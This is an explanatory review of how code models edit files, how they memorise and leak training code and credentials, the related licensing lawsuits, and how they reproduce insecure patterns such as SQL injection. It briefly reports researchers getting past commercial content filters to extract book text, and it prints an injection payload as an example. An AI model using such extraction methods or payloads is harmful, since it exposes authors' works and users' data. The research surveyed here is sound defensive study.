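In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to edit code in different formats. The table gives the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt, averaged over five benchmarks.

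| Format the model learned to write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
| Changed lines only, located by line number | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 31.1% |
| Unified diff, located by line number | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Changed lines with just enough quoted text to locate them | 45.7% |
| Changed lines with at least three quoted lines on each side | 54.4% |
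| Whole functions, located by quoting the old version | 57.3% |

Accuracy stayed well below that of the quoting formats even when the input lines were numbered, which should have let the model simply read off a number. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce bugs, uses search and replace for the same reason. Reproducing a line may be easier than computing its position for a model that copies by matching recent text, as induction heads do.

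Cheng and colleagues' software applied each numbered diff at the stated line without checking the context, so a wrong line number produced a wrong edit. Standard patch programs do check the context, but they would only have rejected the edit.

The function-level format, in which the model writes out the old function and then the new one, also did better than a minimal diff, even though it copies far more. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to models learning from well-formed code and having trouble with loose fragments. The format is still much shorter than the whole file for small changes to long files. The researchers also trained the model on whichever was shorter for each example, the diff or the whole code. Together with the function-level format, this solved 58.0% of tasks, and on long code it cut response time and cost by more than 30%.

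A correctly written edit can still go wrong when the software applies it, because the file may have changed since the model read it. Another edit may have inserted a line, or a formatter may have changed the indentation. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested how edits are applied, without involving a model. He took 640 edits to 224 Python files, defined the correct result of each in advance, and expressed each edit in several formats. He then shifted lines or changed indentation in the files before applying the edits.

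| How the software finds the place | Applied correctly | Refused | Applied wrongly with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, checked against its context | 37.5% to 53.6% | the rest | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

These files were all altered on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often edits fail in normal use. The kind of failure matters more, because an agent that gets a refusal can reread the file and retry, but one that overwrites the wrong line gets a report of success, and the damage may surface much later. For example, if someone adds an import above `area`, "replace line 2" now overwrites `def area(width, height):`, while a search for `return width + height` still finds the right line.

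Editing by quoted text is safe only if the software requires an exact, unique match. When Althoubi let the software take the first of several matches instead of refusing, exact matching silently went wrong in 2.0% of trials. Approximate matching seemed to cause little harm on single edits, but it silently misplaced 39.3% of edits that changed a file in two places, because each piece had less surrounding text to match. Liu found the same weakness in search and replace. Of his 97 correct answers in that format, 11 produced the wrong file because the old text occurred more than once and the software changed the first occurrence. Pointing to a function by name has this problem too. In Althoubi's undisturbed files, it selected the wrong function 12.7% of the time because two functions shared a name.

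Althoubi's remedy was software that requires a minimum amount of quoted text and rejects any edit whose location is uncertain. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also rejected some edits that would have worked.

It is less clear how often models misquote the old text. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin recorded 134 search-and-replace edits by three models, of which 20 failed. In about 11 of the failures, the model's old text didn't resemble the file at all. In about eight, the model had included the line numbers from the display, and one had trailing whitespace. Approximate matching would have fixed almost none of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models mostly either copied a few lines exactly or got them completely wrong.

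Models' edits fail more often when written in a format the models haven't learned. In _can1357's tests, 50.7% of the patches that Grok 4 wrote in Codex's format failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's.

### Lines with short tags

Tagged lines combine a pointer with a check. In the format that _can1357 calls hashline, the software shows the model every line with its number and a code of two or three characters computed from the line's text:

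```
1:a3|def area(width, height):
2:f1|    return width + height
```

The model replaces line `2:f1` without quoting it. If someone has inserted a line above, line 2 now holds different text with a different code, and the software rejects the edit. The model has to copy only a few characters, and the software uses them to check that the model is pointing at the line it read. But a code of two hexadecimal digits, as in this example, has only 256 possible values, so a changed line keeps its old code by chance about once in 256 times. The check also covers only the lines the edit names, so a change elsewhere in the file goes unnoticed.

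_can1357 tested hashline on 180 small bugs planted in the source code of React, a JavaScript library, with 16 models and three runs per task. Codex's patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Hashline matched or beat search and replace for most of them, and the weakest models gained most. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it stopped retrying failed edits.

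These are the results of the format's own inventor, and the largest gains are over a format designed for another company's models. nwyin repeated the comparison with three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages, and hashline did no better than search and replace:

| Model | Python, replace / hashline | TypeScript, replace / hashline | Rust, replace / hashline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 70% | 80% / 85% | 95% / 90% |
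| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% / 50% | 75% / 70% | 45% / 55% |

Each cell covers 20 tasks, so a five-point difference is a single task, and only the Python column shows much of a pattern. nwyin suspects that editing by line is more error-prone in Python because the language relies on indentation. The React test also returned type errors to the model and let it try again, while nwyin's test did not. Results differed much more between models than between formats, at least with the patch format excluded.

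Later variants drop the line number. pi.dev's *pi better edit*, an add-on for a coding agent, gives each line a four-character tag that stays valid when lines above it are added or removed. After each edit it returns the changed lines with new tags, so the model can edit them again without rereading the file.

### Copy commands inside the decoder

Edit formats leave the assembling of the file to software outside the model. Liu's system, Copy-as-Decode, moves that work into decoding and has two commands. One copies a range of lines from the original and the other generates new text. In simplified notation, the fix to `area` becomes:

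```
copy lines 1-1
generate "    return width * height"
```

The software lets the model choose only to copy, generate or finish at the start of a command, and lets it write only line numbers inside a copy command. When the model has chosen a range, the software adds those lines to the output and runs the model over them in one pass, so that the model can take them into account when it continues. LLMA also processes copied text in one pass, but it keeps only the tokens that match the model's own predictions, whereas Copy-as-Decode keeps them all.

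The single pass is where the speed comes from. On Qwen2.5-7B, processing eight known tokens together was 6.8 times as fast as producing them one by one, and 512 tokens were 90.5 times as fast. Liu then calculated the greatest speed-up that this could give on a whole edit:

speed-up ≤ T / (T_gen + sum of N_k / s(N_k) over all copied spans)

T is the number of tokens in the result, T_gen is the number the model must generate, N_k is the length of a copied span, and s(N_k) is the measured advantage for a span of that length. The ceilings were 29.0 times on the documents, 3.4 times on the Python fixes and 4.2 times on the JavaScript fixes.

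The possible speed-up for code is low because the model still has to generate the new text. The Python results contained 8,872 tokens, of which 2,295 were in lines that the model had to generate. Even if copying took no time, the speed-up could be at most 8,872 / 2,295, or 3.9. Copying whole lines is wasteful here because the model has to generate an entire line to change one operator. Copying by token could cover 91% of the Python tokens, but the model would have to choose its positions more finely.

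These speed limits are calculated on the assumption that the model always picks the right lines, and nobody has measured a complete system running at anything like these speeds. The formula also leaves out the steps needed to write the commands. Adding two steps for each stretch of new text lowers the Python figure to 2.8. Liu did time an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model on ordinary serving software. Asking for the commands instead of the full text made responses anywhere from half as fast to 3.3 times as fast, but this test left out the single-pass copying and didn't score the edits.

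Picking the right lines is the hard part. Liu took commands that reproduced all 482 edits exactly and randomly moved each end of every copied range by up to one line in either direction. Exact matches fell from 100% to 15.5%. A typical edit copies the lines before and after the change, so its two ranges have four ends. The ends at the top and bottom of the file stay correct two-thirds of the time, because the software ignores a move outside the file, and the other two stay correct one-third of the time. All four are correct in only about 5% of cases. Each remaining error drops or repeats a line, and the commands contain no quoted text or tags that would reveal it.

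Liu also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the commands. Before this training, it fixed none of 33 held-out Python bugs. It produced the exact reference fix in 12% of 99 attempts after training on 131 examples, and in 17% after 385 examples. At least one line number was wrong in 64% to 75% of the attempts. The model correctly identified the start of a copied range about 65% of the time and the end 45% to 51% of the time.

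The training sets were tiny, and exact match rejects correct fixes that differ from the reference, so the pilot is weak evidence about what a larger model could do. In a version that gave the same commands as ordinary instructions, without the faster copying, GPT-5-mini got 80% exactly right.

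## Reproducing code from the training data

Copy commands and edit formats help a model reuse text from its input, whereas recalled code comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Recalled code causes problems that copied code usually doesn't, because the programmer often can't tell who wrote it or what license covers it, and it may contain someone's password.

### How researchers measure recall

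Verbatim memorisation, the strictest definition, counts only output that repeats a training passage token for token. Near-verbatim memorisation also allows small differences, such as a changed comment or a renamed variable. For example, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) counts a function as near-verbatim if its BLEU score against the original is at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

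A passage is discoverable if the model continues it correctly from its original opening, and extractable if a person can find any prompt that makes the model produce it. Testing for discoverability requires the training data, which contains the openings. An attacker usually doesn't have that data and has to find another prompt that works.

The law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes extraction, in which someone tries to get training text out of a model, from regurgitation, in which the model outputs training text without anyone trying to get it. Researchers have rarely measured regurgitation, so how often it happens in ordinary use is poorly understood.

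The result also depends on how the software picks tokens. Much early work always took the most probable token, which gives one continuation per prompt. Suppose a model gives the original 50-token continuation a probability of 0.1%, an average of 87% per token. Always taking the most probable token will still miss the exact match if a wrong token ranks first at even one position. Drawing 1,000 continuations at random gives a 63% chance of seeing the original at least once. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised a passage.

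### Recall, convention or a fresh solution

A match with the training data can also come from ordinary prediction, because much code follows fixed formulas. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called memorisation accuracy, which checks at each position whether the model's most probable next token is correct, given the true text so far. In one example, the training text is "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." The model gets six of the 11 predictions right, for a score of 55%. But it predicts `PyGithub` for `EasyBuild` and `VSC` for `HPC`, so its score comes from predicting the formula, not the names.

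A short, well-known algorithm is a harder case. Asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a code model might write:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

Many repositories contain the same Python lines for Euclid's algorithm, so the output will match the training data. But there are few sensible ways to write it in Python, and a programmer who had never seen this version could easily produce it. Renaming the variables in the prompt can separate copying from recall, but it doesn't help here. If the prompt starts with `def gcd(m, n):`, a good model will write `m, n = n, m % n` whether it is adapting a remembered passage or working out the method.

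Arbitrary details are better evidence of recall. A function in the video game Quake III Arena computes 1/√x quickly using the constant `0x5f3759df`. There are about 4.3 billion eight-digit hexadecimal numbers, and others close to this one work about as well, so a model that writes exactly this constant without seeing it in the prompt is almost certainly recalling it. Many files and articles reproduce the function, so we can't tell from the output which of them the model learned it from.

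The ideal test would compare two models trained identically, except that one never saw the passage. If only the model that saw the passage can reproduce it, the cause is recall, which researchers call counterfactual memorisation. Training a second large model for every passage would cost far too much, so researchers often compare a model with an earlier saved version of itself. The test is nearly meaningless for `gcd`, since removing one file would leave all the other copies in the training data.

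Lemley and Cooper describe a check for books that takes fewer resources. Researchers measured the probability that a model assigns to text that can't have been in its training data, such as a sequel published after training. The results ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶, so a probability of one in 1,000 for a passage is not due to chance. A check on code would need unseen functions as short and conventional as the ones under test, because a model can assign `gcd` a high probability without having memorised any particular copy.

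### Measurements on code models

GitHub examined suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, in 2021. It reported that long verbatim matches were rare and that most of them involved text found in many files.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues generated text from an empty prompt and searched for it in the training data. The same year, Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured discoverable recall by giving models the openings of training passages and comparing the continuations with the originals. Salerno and colleagues (2025) used the second method and also tested models after fine-tuning for particular tasks. According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025), this earlier work found that code models recalled less than general-purpose models but could output email addresses and API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services.

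In a June 2026 study, Meeus and colleagues separate recall from ordinary prediction more carefully. Their main model was OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its training data and saved versions from different stages of training. They compared the version before one late stage, the reference model, with the version after it, the target model. They picked functions of 10 to 50 lines from that stage's data and had another model select those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. Most sets had 5,000 functions. Each prompt contained the function's first line and the code before it, up to 250 tokens, and the models always generated the most probable token.

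On one set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter target model reproduced 1.6% near-verbatim, and the reference model reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% were near-verbatim in the target's output but not in the reference's, so counting all of the target's near-verbatim matches would have made the effect of this training look three times as large. Across all the models and languages, 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were near-verbatim only in the target's output.

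The researchers then looked for what they call functional memorisation, where a model recalls a function's behaviour but writes the code differently. An AI coding agent set up an environment for each function, wrote ten inputs, and ran the original and the model's version on all of them. It compared return values, errors, file changes and other effects. A function counted as functionally memorised if the target model's version matched on at least 80% of the inputs, its BLEU score was below 0.75, and the reference model's version failed the behaviour test.

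In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model reproduced the logic in completely restructured code, which had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but behaved the same as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version did not match the original's behaviour on any of them.

By this test, the 32-billion-parameter model had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the set. Two older models, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B, had memorised 0.3% to 0.5%. Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that looked near-verbatim didn't behave like the originals.

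Some of the functional matches may reflect general coding skill rather than recall, because the target model had trained on much more than the selected functions. That skill could produce a more conventional function, though not the city values. The behaviour test can also be too easy, since it requires only two different results among the ten inputs. If the original returns "false" for eight of them, a version that always returns "false" passes. The reference model could pass in the same way, which partly offsets the problem. The comparison can also undercount recall, because some of the functions had been in OLMo-3's earlier training data and anything the reference model had already memorised is left out.

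Recall of training data also affects coding benchmarks. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug fixes on GitHub, after finding that leading models reproduced the correct fixes exactly or almost exactly.

### What raises recall

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect. In Meeus and colleagues' Python data, functions that the model reproduced near-verbatim averaged 4.8 close textual duplicates, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions that it recalled in different wording averaged fewer than one textual duplicate. But they averaged 83 semantic duplicates, which have a similar purpose but different text, compared with 14 for functions that weren't recalled. The model seems to learn a function's wording from textual duplicates and its logic from semantic ones.

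Larger models recall more of their training data. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had 20% to 70% higher rates of functional memorisation than the 7-billion-parameter version, which trained on the same data. Catal and colleagues also found that models were more likely to recall simple snippets, which compress well, than complex ones.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models reproduce more of their training data when the prompt contains more of the original text. A common line of code can have many continuations in the training data, but 20 lines from one file may have only one. A programmer working on a modified copy of a public project therefore unintentionally supplies long passages of the original as prompts. Differences in prompt length also make published rates hard to compare, since Catal and colleagues used 50-token prompts and Meeus and colleagues allowed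 up to 250.

### Credentials in the training data

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code they publish. Chu and colleagues scanned 5.3 million Python files from a common training collection and found sensitive information in 939,665 of them, about 18%. Their definition included email and IP addresses as well as keys.

They then tested two small models, CodeParrot-small and CodeGen-350M, on about half a million of these files each. They scored only the sensitive parts and counted a file as memorised if the model's memorisation accuracy was above its average on unseen code, which was 46% for CodeParrot-small and 49% for CodeGen-350M. CodeParrot-small exceeded its threshold on 376,740 files and CodeGen-350M on 363,806, or about 7% of the whole collection.

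This doesn't mean that anyone could extract secrets from 7% of the files. The model was given the true text before each token, so an early mistake didn't affect later predictions. Even at 90% accuracy, a 20-token key would typically contain two wrong tokens. Email addresses are also easy to guess. In Chu and colleagues' illustration of memorisation, the prompt is a copyright line ending with the name Daniel, and the answer is `daniel@gmail.com`. A model could copy the name from the prompt and add the most common email provider.

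The threshold is too lenient for random keys. A model that had never seen a key would get almost none of its tokens right, so 40% accuracy would be strong evidence of partial recall, yet it would count as safe. Chu and colleagues did find much stronger cases, collecting 10,000 samples with accuracy of around 90% or more for each of five models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

A realistic-looking key in a model's output may be made up. Only a match with the training data, or a service that accepts the key, can confirm that it is real. Secrets that a model repeats from its current input are a separate problem, as are the insecure coding patterns it learns from its training data.

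### Defences during training

Removing duplicates before training addresses the best-documented cause of recall, and many developers already do it to improve their models. The usual methods compare text, so they should mostly reduce near-verbatim recall. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing semantic duplicates too, but they didn't train a model on data filtered this way. Removing them could make a model worse, because it learns different ways to write a function from these variants. Removing duplicates also can't fix a model that has already been trained, and Chu and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on deduplicated data still memorise a great deal.

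Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. During training, the software computes each example's update to the weights, shrinks any update above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. A number called ε measures the protection. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10.

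Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code models on 25 popular GitHub projects, once normally and once at each of these three levels of protection. They took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from the training data, gave the models the first half of each, and sampled five continuations. They counted exact and close matches, leaving out passages the models could already reproduce before fine-tuning.

Licence texts were recalled most often. With ε at 10, recall fell by about 70% for licences and nearly 100% for import statements, but only about 20% for control flow, such as `if` statements and loops. Stronger protection made no significant further difference. A guarantee with a factor of 22,000 gives almost no protection, so the improvement at that level must have come from the practical effect of the noise and the size limit. Licences were still recalled most often afterwards. The guarantee covers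 one snippet at a time, so it offers little protection to a text that appears in many files.

The models passed about as many programming tests with differential privacy as without it, and Catal and colleagues report no significant increase in training time or energy use. But a paired test on six models can reach the usual level of significance only if all six change in the same direction, so the lack of a significant loss is weak evidence that differential privacy does no harm. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which differential privacy made models noticeably worse, especially at learning rare patterns. The fine-tuning data had only 2.6 million tokens, so we can also infer little from the experiment about the effects of training a whole model this way.

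### Changing a trained model

Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen text. The simplest method reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of each token in the passage, but this also damages the model's general knowledge of code. Chu and colleagues' method, CodeEraser, reverses training only on the secret within the passage. It trains normally on the surrounding code and keeps the model's predictions on other memorised code close to the original.

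CodeEraser cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's memorisation accuracy on the chosen secrets from 96% to 8%. The model solved 61.1% of a set of programming tasks on the first attempt before erasure and 61.7% afterwards, compared with only 40.7% after the simple method. Erasing 32 samples took about 25 minutes and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory, far less than retraining.

The result was less convincing for CodeGen-350M, which still had 45% accuracy on the secrets after unlearning. This counted as forgotten because the threshold was 49%. The tests also started from the original text, so they don't show whether a different prompt could still bring the secrets out. Unlearning works only on secrets that someone has identified, and it doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so cancelling a leaked key is still the safest response.

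Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tried to reduce verbatim recall in general instead of removing particular passages. They found 16,000 passages that a model reproduced closely, had a larger model paraphrase each one, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The web and book columns give the share of passages in which more than half of the continuation matched the original. The next column gives the share of 11-word sequences in the model's creative writing that also occur in a large text collection.

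| Version | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Famous texts quoted on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| After ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning removed recall of the chosen books but had little effect on other text, while ParaPO reduced recall everywhere. ParaPO also left the model barely able to quote famous texts and lowered its score on maths problems from 58.0% to 53.5%. A later version used a short instruction to allow or forbid copying. A chat model kept almost all its ability to quote when copying was allowed, and its recall of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6% when copying was forbidden, though it also followed other instructions less well.

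All of these tests used prose. A code model also has to copy exactly from its input, for example when it edits a file, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their training interferes with that. Training a code model to prefer paraphrases could lead it to reproduce what memorized code does without repeating the exact text. Meeus and colleagues tried a similar method on code, where the preferred answers were rewritten functions that behaved the same as the originals. It gave the best balance of the methods they tested, though every method made the model somewhat worse at writing code.

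### Checking the output

A filter compares a model's output with an index of public code. It can block a match, or show the programmer where the matching code came from and under which licence. GitHub offers both options for Copilot. Filtering doesn't change the model, so it loses no ability, but anyone who runs an open model can leave the filter out.

Exact matching is easy to evade, even by accident. Suppose a public project contains this function:

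```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    total = sum(values[:window])
    result = [total / window]
    for i in range(window, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - window]
        result.append(total / window)
    return result
```

Suppose a model reproduces a 243-character function from its training data but renames the variable `total` to `running`. The name occurs four times, so the matching text breaks into five pieces, the longest of which has 60 characters. A filter that blocks matches of 150 characters or more would let the function through. Lowering the limit to 50 would catch it, but would also block a lot of ordinary code that happens to share a line or two with a public project.

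A better filter could replace every name with a numbered placeholder before comparing code, which would catch copies with renamed variables. It would still miss copies that use a different kind of loop, and it would match more unrelated code, since many short functions look alike without their names.

Running the code to compare its behaviour takes two to five minutes per function, which is too slow for a coding assistant. Meeus and colleagues found that a language model could do the comparison instead. It caught 68% of functionally equivalent outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. But only about 2% of the outputs in that test were equivalent. At that rate, out of 10,000 functions, the model would catch about 134 and wrongly flag about 98, so roughly four in ten warnings would be false.

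Lemley and Cooper also report that researchers got past the content filters of four commercial systems and extracted long passages from books. The researchers needed no special trick to extract text from two of the systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. A filter on public code also can't detect text from private sources.

### What licences require

Open-source licences let other people use and change code on certain conditions. The most common is attribution, which means that any copy of the code, or any work derived from it, must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. Share-alike licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a program built on the code to offer the whole program on the same terms and make its source code available.

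A model that reproduces a function often leaves out the notice, and the programmer may not know it exists. A company could then break a share-alike licence by shipping the function in a closed-source product. A reproduced notice isn't reliable either, because the model can get the standard wording right but name the wrong project, as in the EasyBuild example.

These conditions apply only where copyright does, and copyright protects how a program is written, not the method it uses. The short `gcd` function contains almost nothing that copyright would protect. Code that behaves like the original but has different wording and structure may not infringe. Meeus and colleagues call any leak of the functions they selected a violation of intellectual property, which goes further than copyright does.

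The main American lawsuit over this began in 2022, when several programmers whose GitHub code had been used to train Copilot sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, only three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA forbids intentionally removing copyright management information, such as the author's name and copyright notice, and knowingly distributing works from which someone has removed it. The programmers cited examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost verbatim without the notices.

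The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the DMCA claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the copyright information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The law forbids removing or altering the information, and the court held that leaving it out of a new work is neither, although the author loses the credit either way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the lawsuit as an attempt to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

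The decision leaves most of the licence question open. The two contract claims weren't part of the appeal, and the court refused to consider a separate argument about the input side of the system because the programmers had forfeited it. The remaining claims don't include ordinary copyright infringement, so the case doesn't settle whether a model's almost verbatim copy of a function infringes the copyright of the function's author. The court did accept that the risk of Copilot reproducing the programmers' code was substantial enough to let them sue.

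### Whether the model itself contains copies

A separate legal argument concerns the model's weights. If they contain a copy of a protected work, making the model is infringement unless a defence applies, even if nobody prompts it to produce the work. Each download of an open model would make another copy, so companies that release their weights would face greater liability than those that keep them private. A court could even order the model destroyed.

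Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. American courts haven't decided the question, although the US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a copy.

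The argument that a model's weights are a copy of its training data relies on the model's ability to reproduce that data. American law defines a copy as an object from which someone can reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary. A compressed music file counts as a copy, even though its data looks nothing like the song. Lemley and Cooper point to the open model Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short piece of its opening. Given any 50 tokens of the book, the model had at least a 95% chance of writing the next 50 exactly. Because the prompt contained so little of the book, the rest must have come from the weights.

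Opponents answer that weights aren't files and that nobody can read a work directly from them. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, which takes a further step to produce the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain scan needs a separate system for that step, while a language model generates the text itself. They add that careful tests rule out the prompt as the source of the text.

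They take another objection more seriously. A model gives some probability to an enormous number of possible texts, and it can't contain copies of them all. You can type *Hamlet* in a word processor, but nobody would say that the word processor contains the play. If a passage comes out once in 1,000 attempts, it seems odd to say that the model stores that one output but not the other 999. But the memorised passage may be 100,000 times as likely as any single one of the others.

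Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that courts will look at how easily someone can extract a work from a model. A model probably contains a copy of a work if it reliably reproduces it from a simple prompt, but probably contains only the ingredients if that takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. The answer would then differ for each work and each model. They never managed to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was also in Llama's training data, in their tests. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits the article discusses.

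Under this approach, the functions that Meeus and colleagues recovered near-verbatim could count as copies, because a model that always picks the most probable token will normally produce the same output again. But the prompts contained up to 250 tokens from the original file, far more text than it took to get a whole novel out of Llama. A court would also have to find enough original expression in a function of 10 to 50 lines.

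Even if a model contains a copy, its developer may have a defence. A court might treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to matter, which would make filters legally useful. Fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, might also apply. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, and Lemley and Cooper think much of the same reasoning could cover a copy inside the model.

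That defence has been less certain since September 2026, when another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a former legal-research company that had trained its search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court stressed that its ruling wasn't about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

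## Reproducing insecure code and secrets

A model can write insecure code without reproducing any particular program. Public code contains many shortcuts that work until someone attacks them, and a model learns these in training, which is also the source of recalled credentials and invented package names. If the files it reads while working contain a flaw or a password, the model can copy that too.

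Take a Python file with two functions that build a database query by joining strings:

```python
def find_user(db, email):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

def find_order(db, code):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'")
```

A programmer asks for a third function that finds an invoice by its number. These are two possible answers:

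```python
# Same style as the file
def find_invoice(db, number):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")

# Value kept separate from the query
def find_invoice(db, number):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,))
```

Both versions return the right invoice for an ordinary number, so both would pass a functional test. But the first version makes whatever the user typed part of the database command. Someone who enters `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets every invoice. This flaw is called SQL injection. In the second version, the database receives the value separately and never reads it as part of the command.

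To match the two earlier functions, the new function should use the same arguments, the same `db.execute` call and the same joined string, but only the joined string has to change for security. Copying makes that string more likely, because both earlier functions continue the query with a quotation mark and a plus sign. A careful programmer would write the safe version and then fix the other two functions, or at least mention them.

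### Changing only the neighbouring code

If a model writes the joined string in this file, the output doesn't show whether the model learned the pattern in training or copied it from the two functions above. A researcher can test this by changing only the surrounding code and keeping the model and request the same. Flaws that appear when the file contains no other queries can't have been copied from it. If flaws become more common when the neighbouring queries are unsafe, the increase comes from the surrounding code.

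Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, ran a small version of this experiment on GitHub Copilot. They asked it for a Python function that removes an email address from a subscription database, and counted how many of its suggestions allowed SQL injection:

| Other code in the file | Valid suggestions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| No other query | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| A safe query function | 18 | 0 |
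| A vulnerable query function | 18 | 17 (94%) |

They also tried 14 other changes to the prompt, such as misspelling words or naming a different author. The share of vulnerable suggestions ranged from 16% to 57% across these changes, so a difference of a few suggestions means little. The neighbouring query had a much larger effect than any of them.

The flaw appeared 24% of the time when there was no unsafe query to copy, but this does not show that unsafe queries in the training data caused it.

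### Flaws that come from training

Pearce and colleagues also gave Copilot a wider set of tasks, each of which could lead to a known type of weakness, and about 44% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. When asked to store a password, Copilot often used MD5, an old hash function that is far too fast to protect passwords from guessing. Its top suggestion was still vulnerable when the file already imported `bcrypt`, a password-hashing library.

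*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) tested Copilot at 153 places where programmers had once written a vulnerability. Copilot wrote the same vulnerability in 51 of them, the correct fix in 39, and something else in the other 63.

Newer benchmarks usually request a working feature without mentioning security, then test the finished program with attacks. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, an agent had three separate tasks: writing a function, a whole file and a project's source files. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes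 SecureVibeBench, which has 105 tasks in C and C++. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, removed a piece of code from each of 145 files and asked models to write the missing code.

| Benchmark | Systems | Code works | Code works and resists the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Six agents | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| SecureVibeBench | Best agent and model | not given | 23.8% |
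| Yu and colleagues | Average of six models, shown one file | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure rate in Wu and colleagues' test, at 25.1%. Even the best agent wrote secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so an agent that wrote a secure function would not necessarily write the whole file securely.

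In the three benchmarks that give both figures, most of the working programs were open to attack, a much higher share than researchers have found in ordinary code. Every benchmark task comes from code in which someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues chose the hardest of the public cases they considered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 GitHub files that programmers had attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate, with a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites another study that found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets from Copilot and similar tools.

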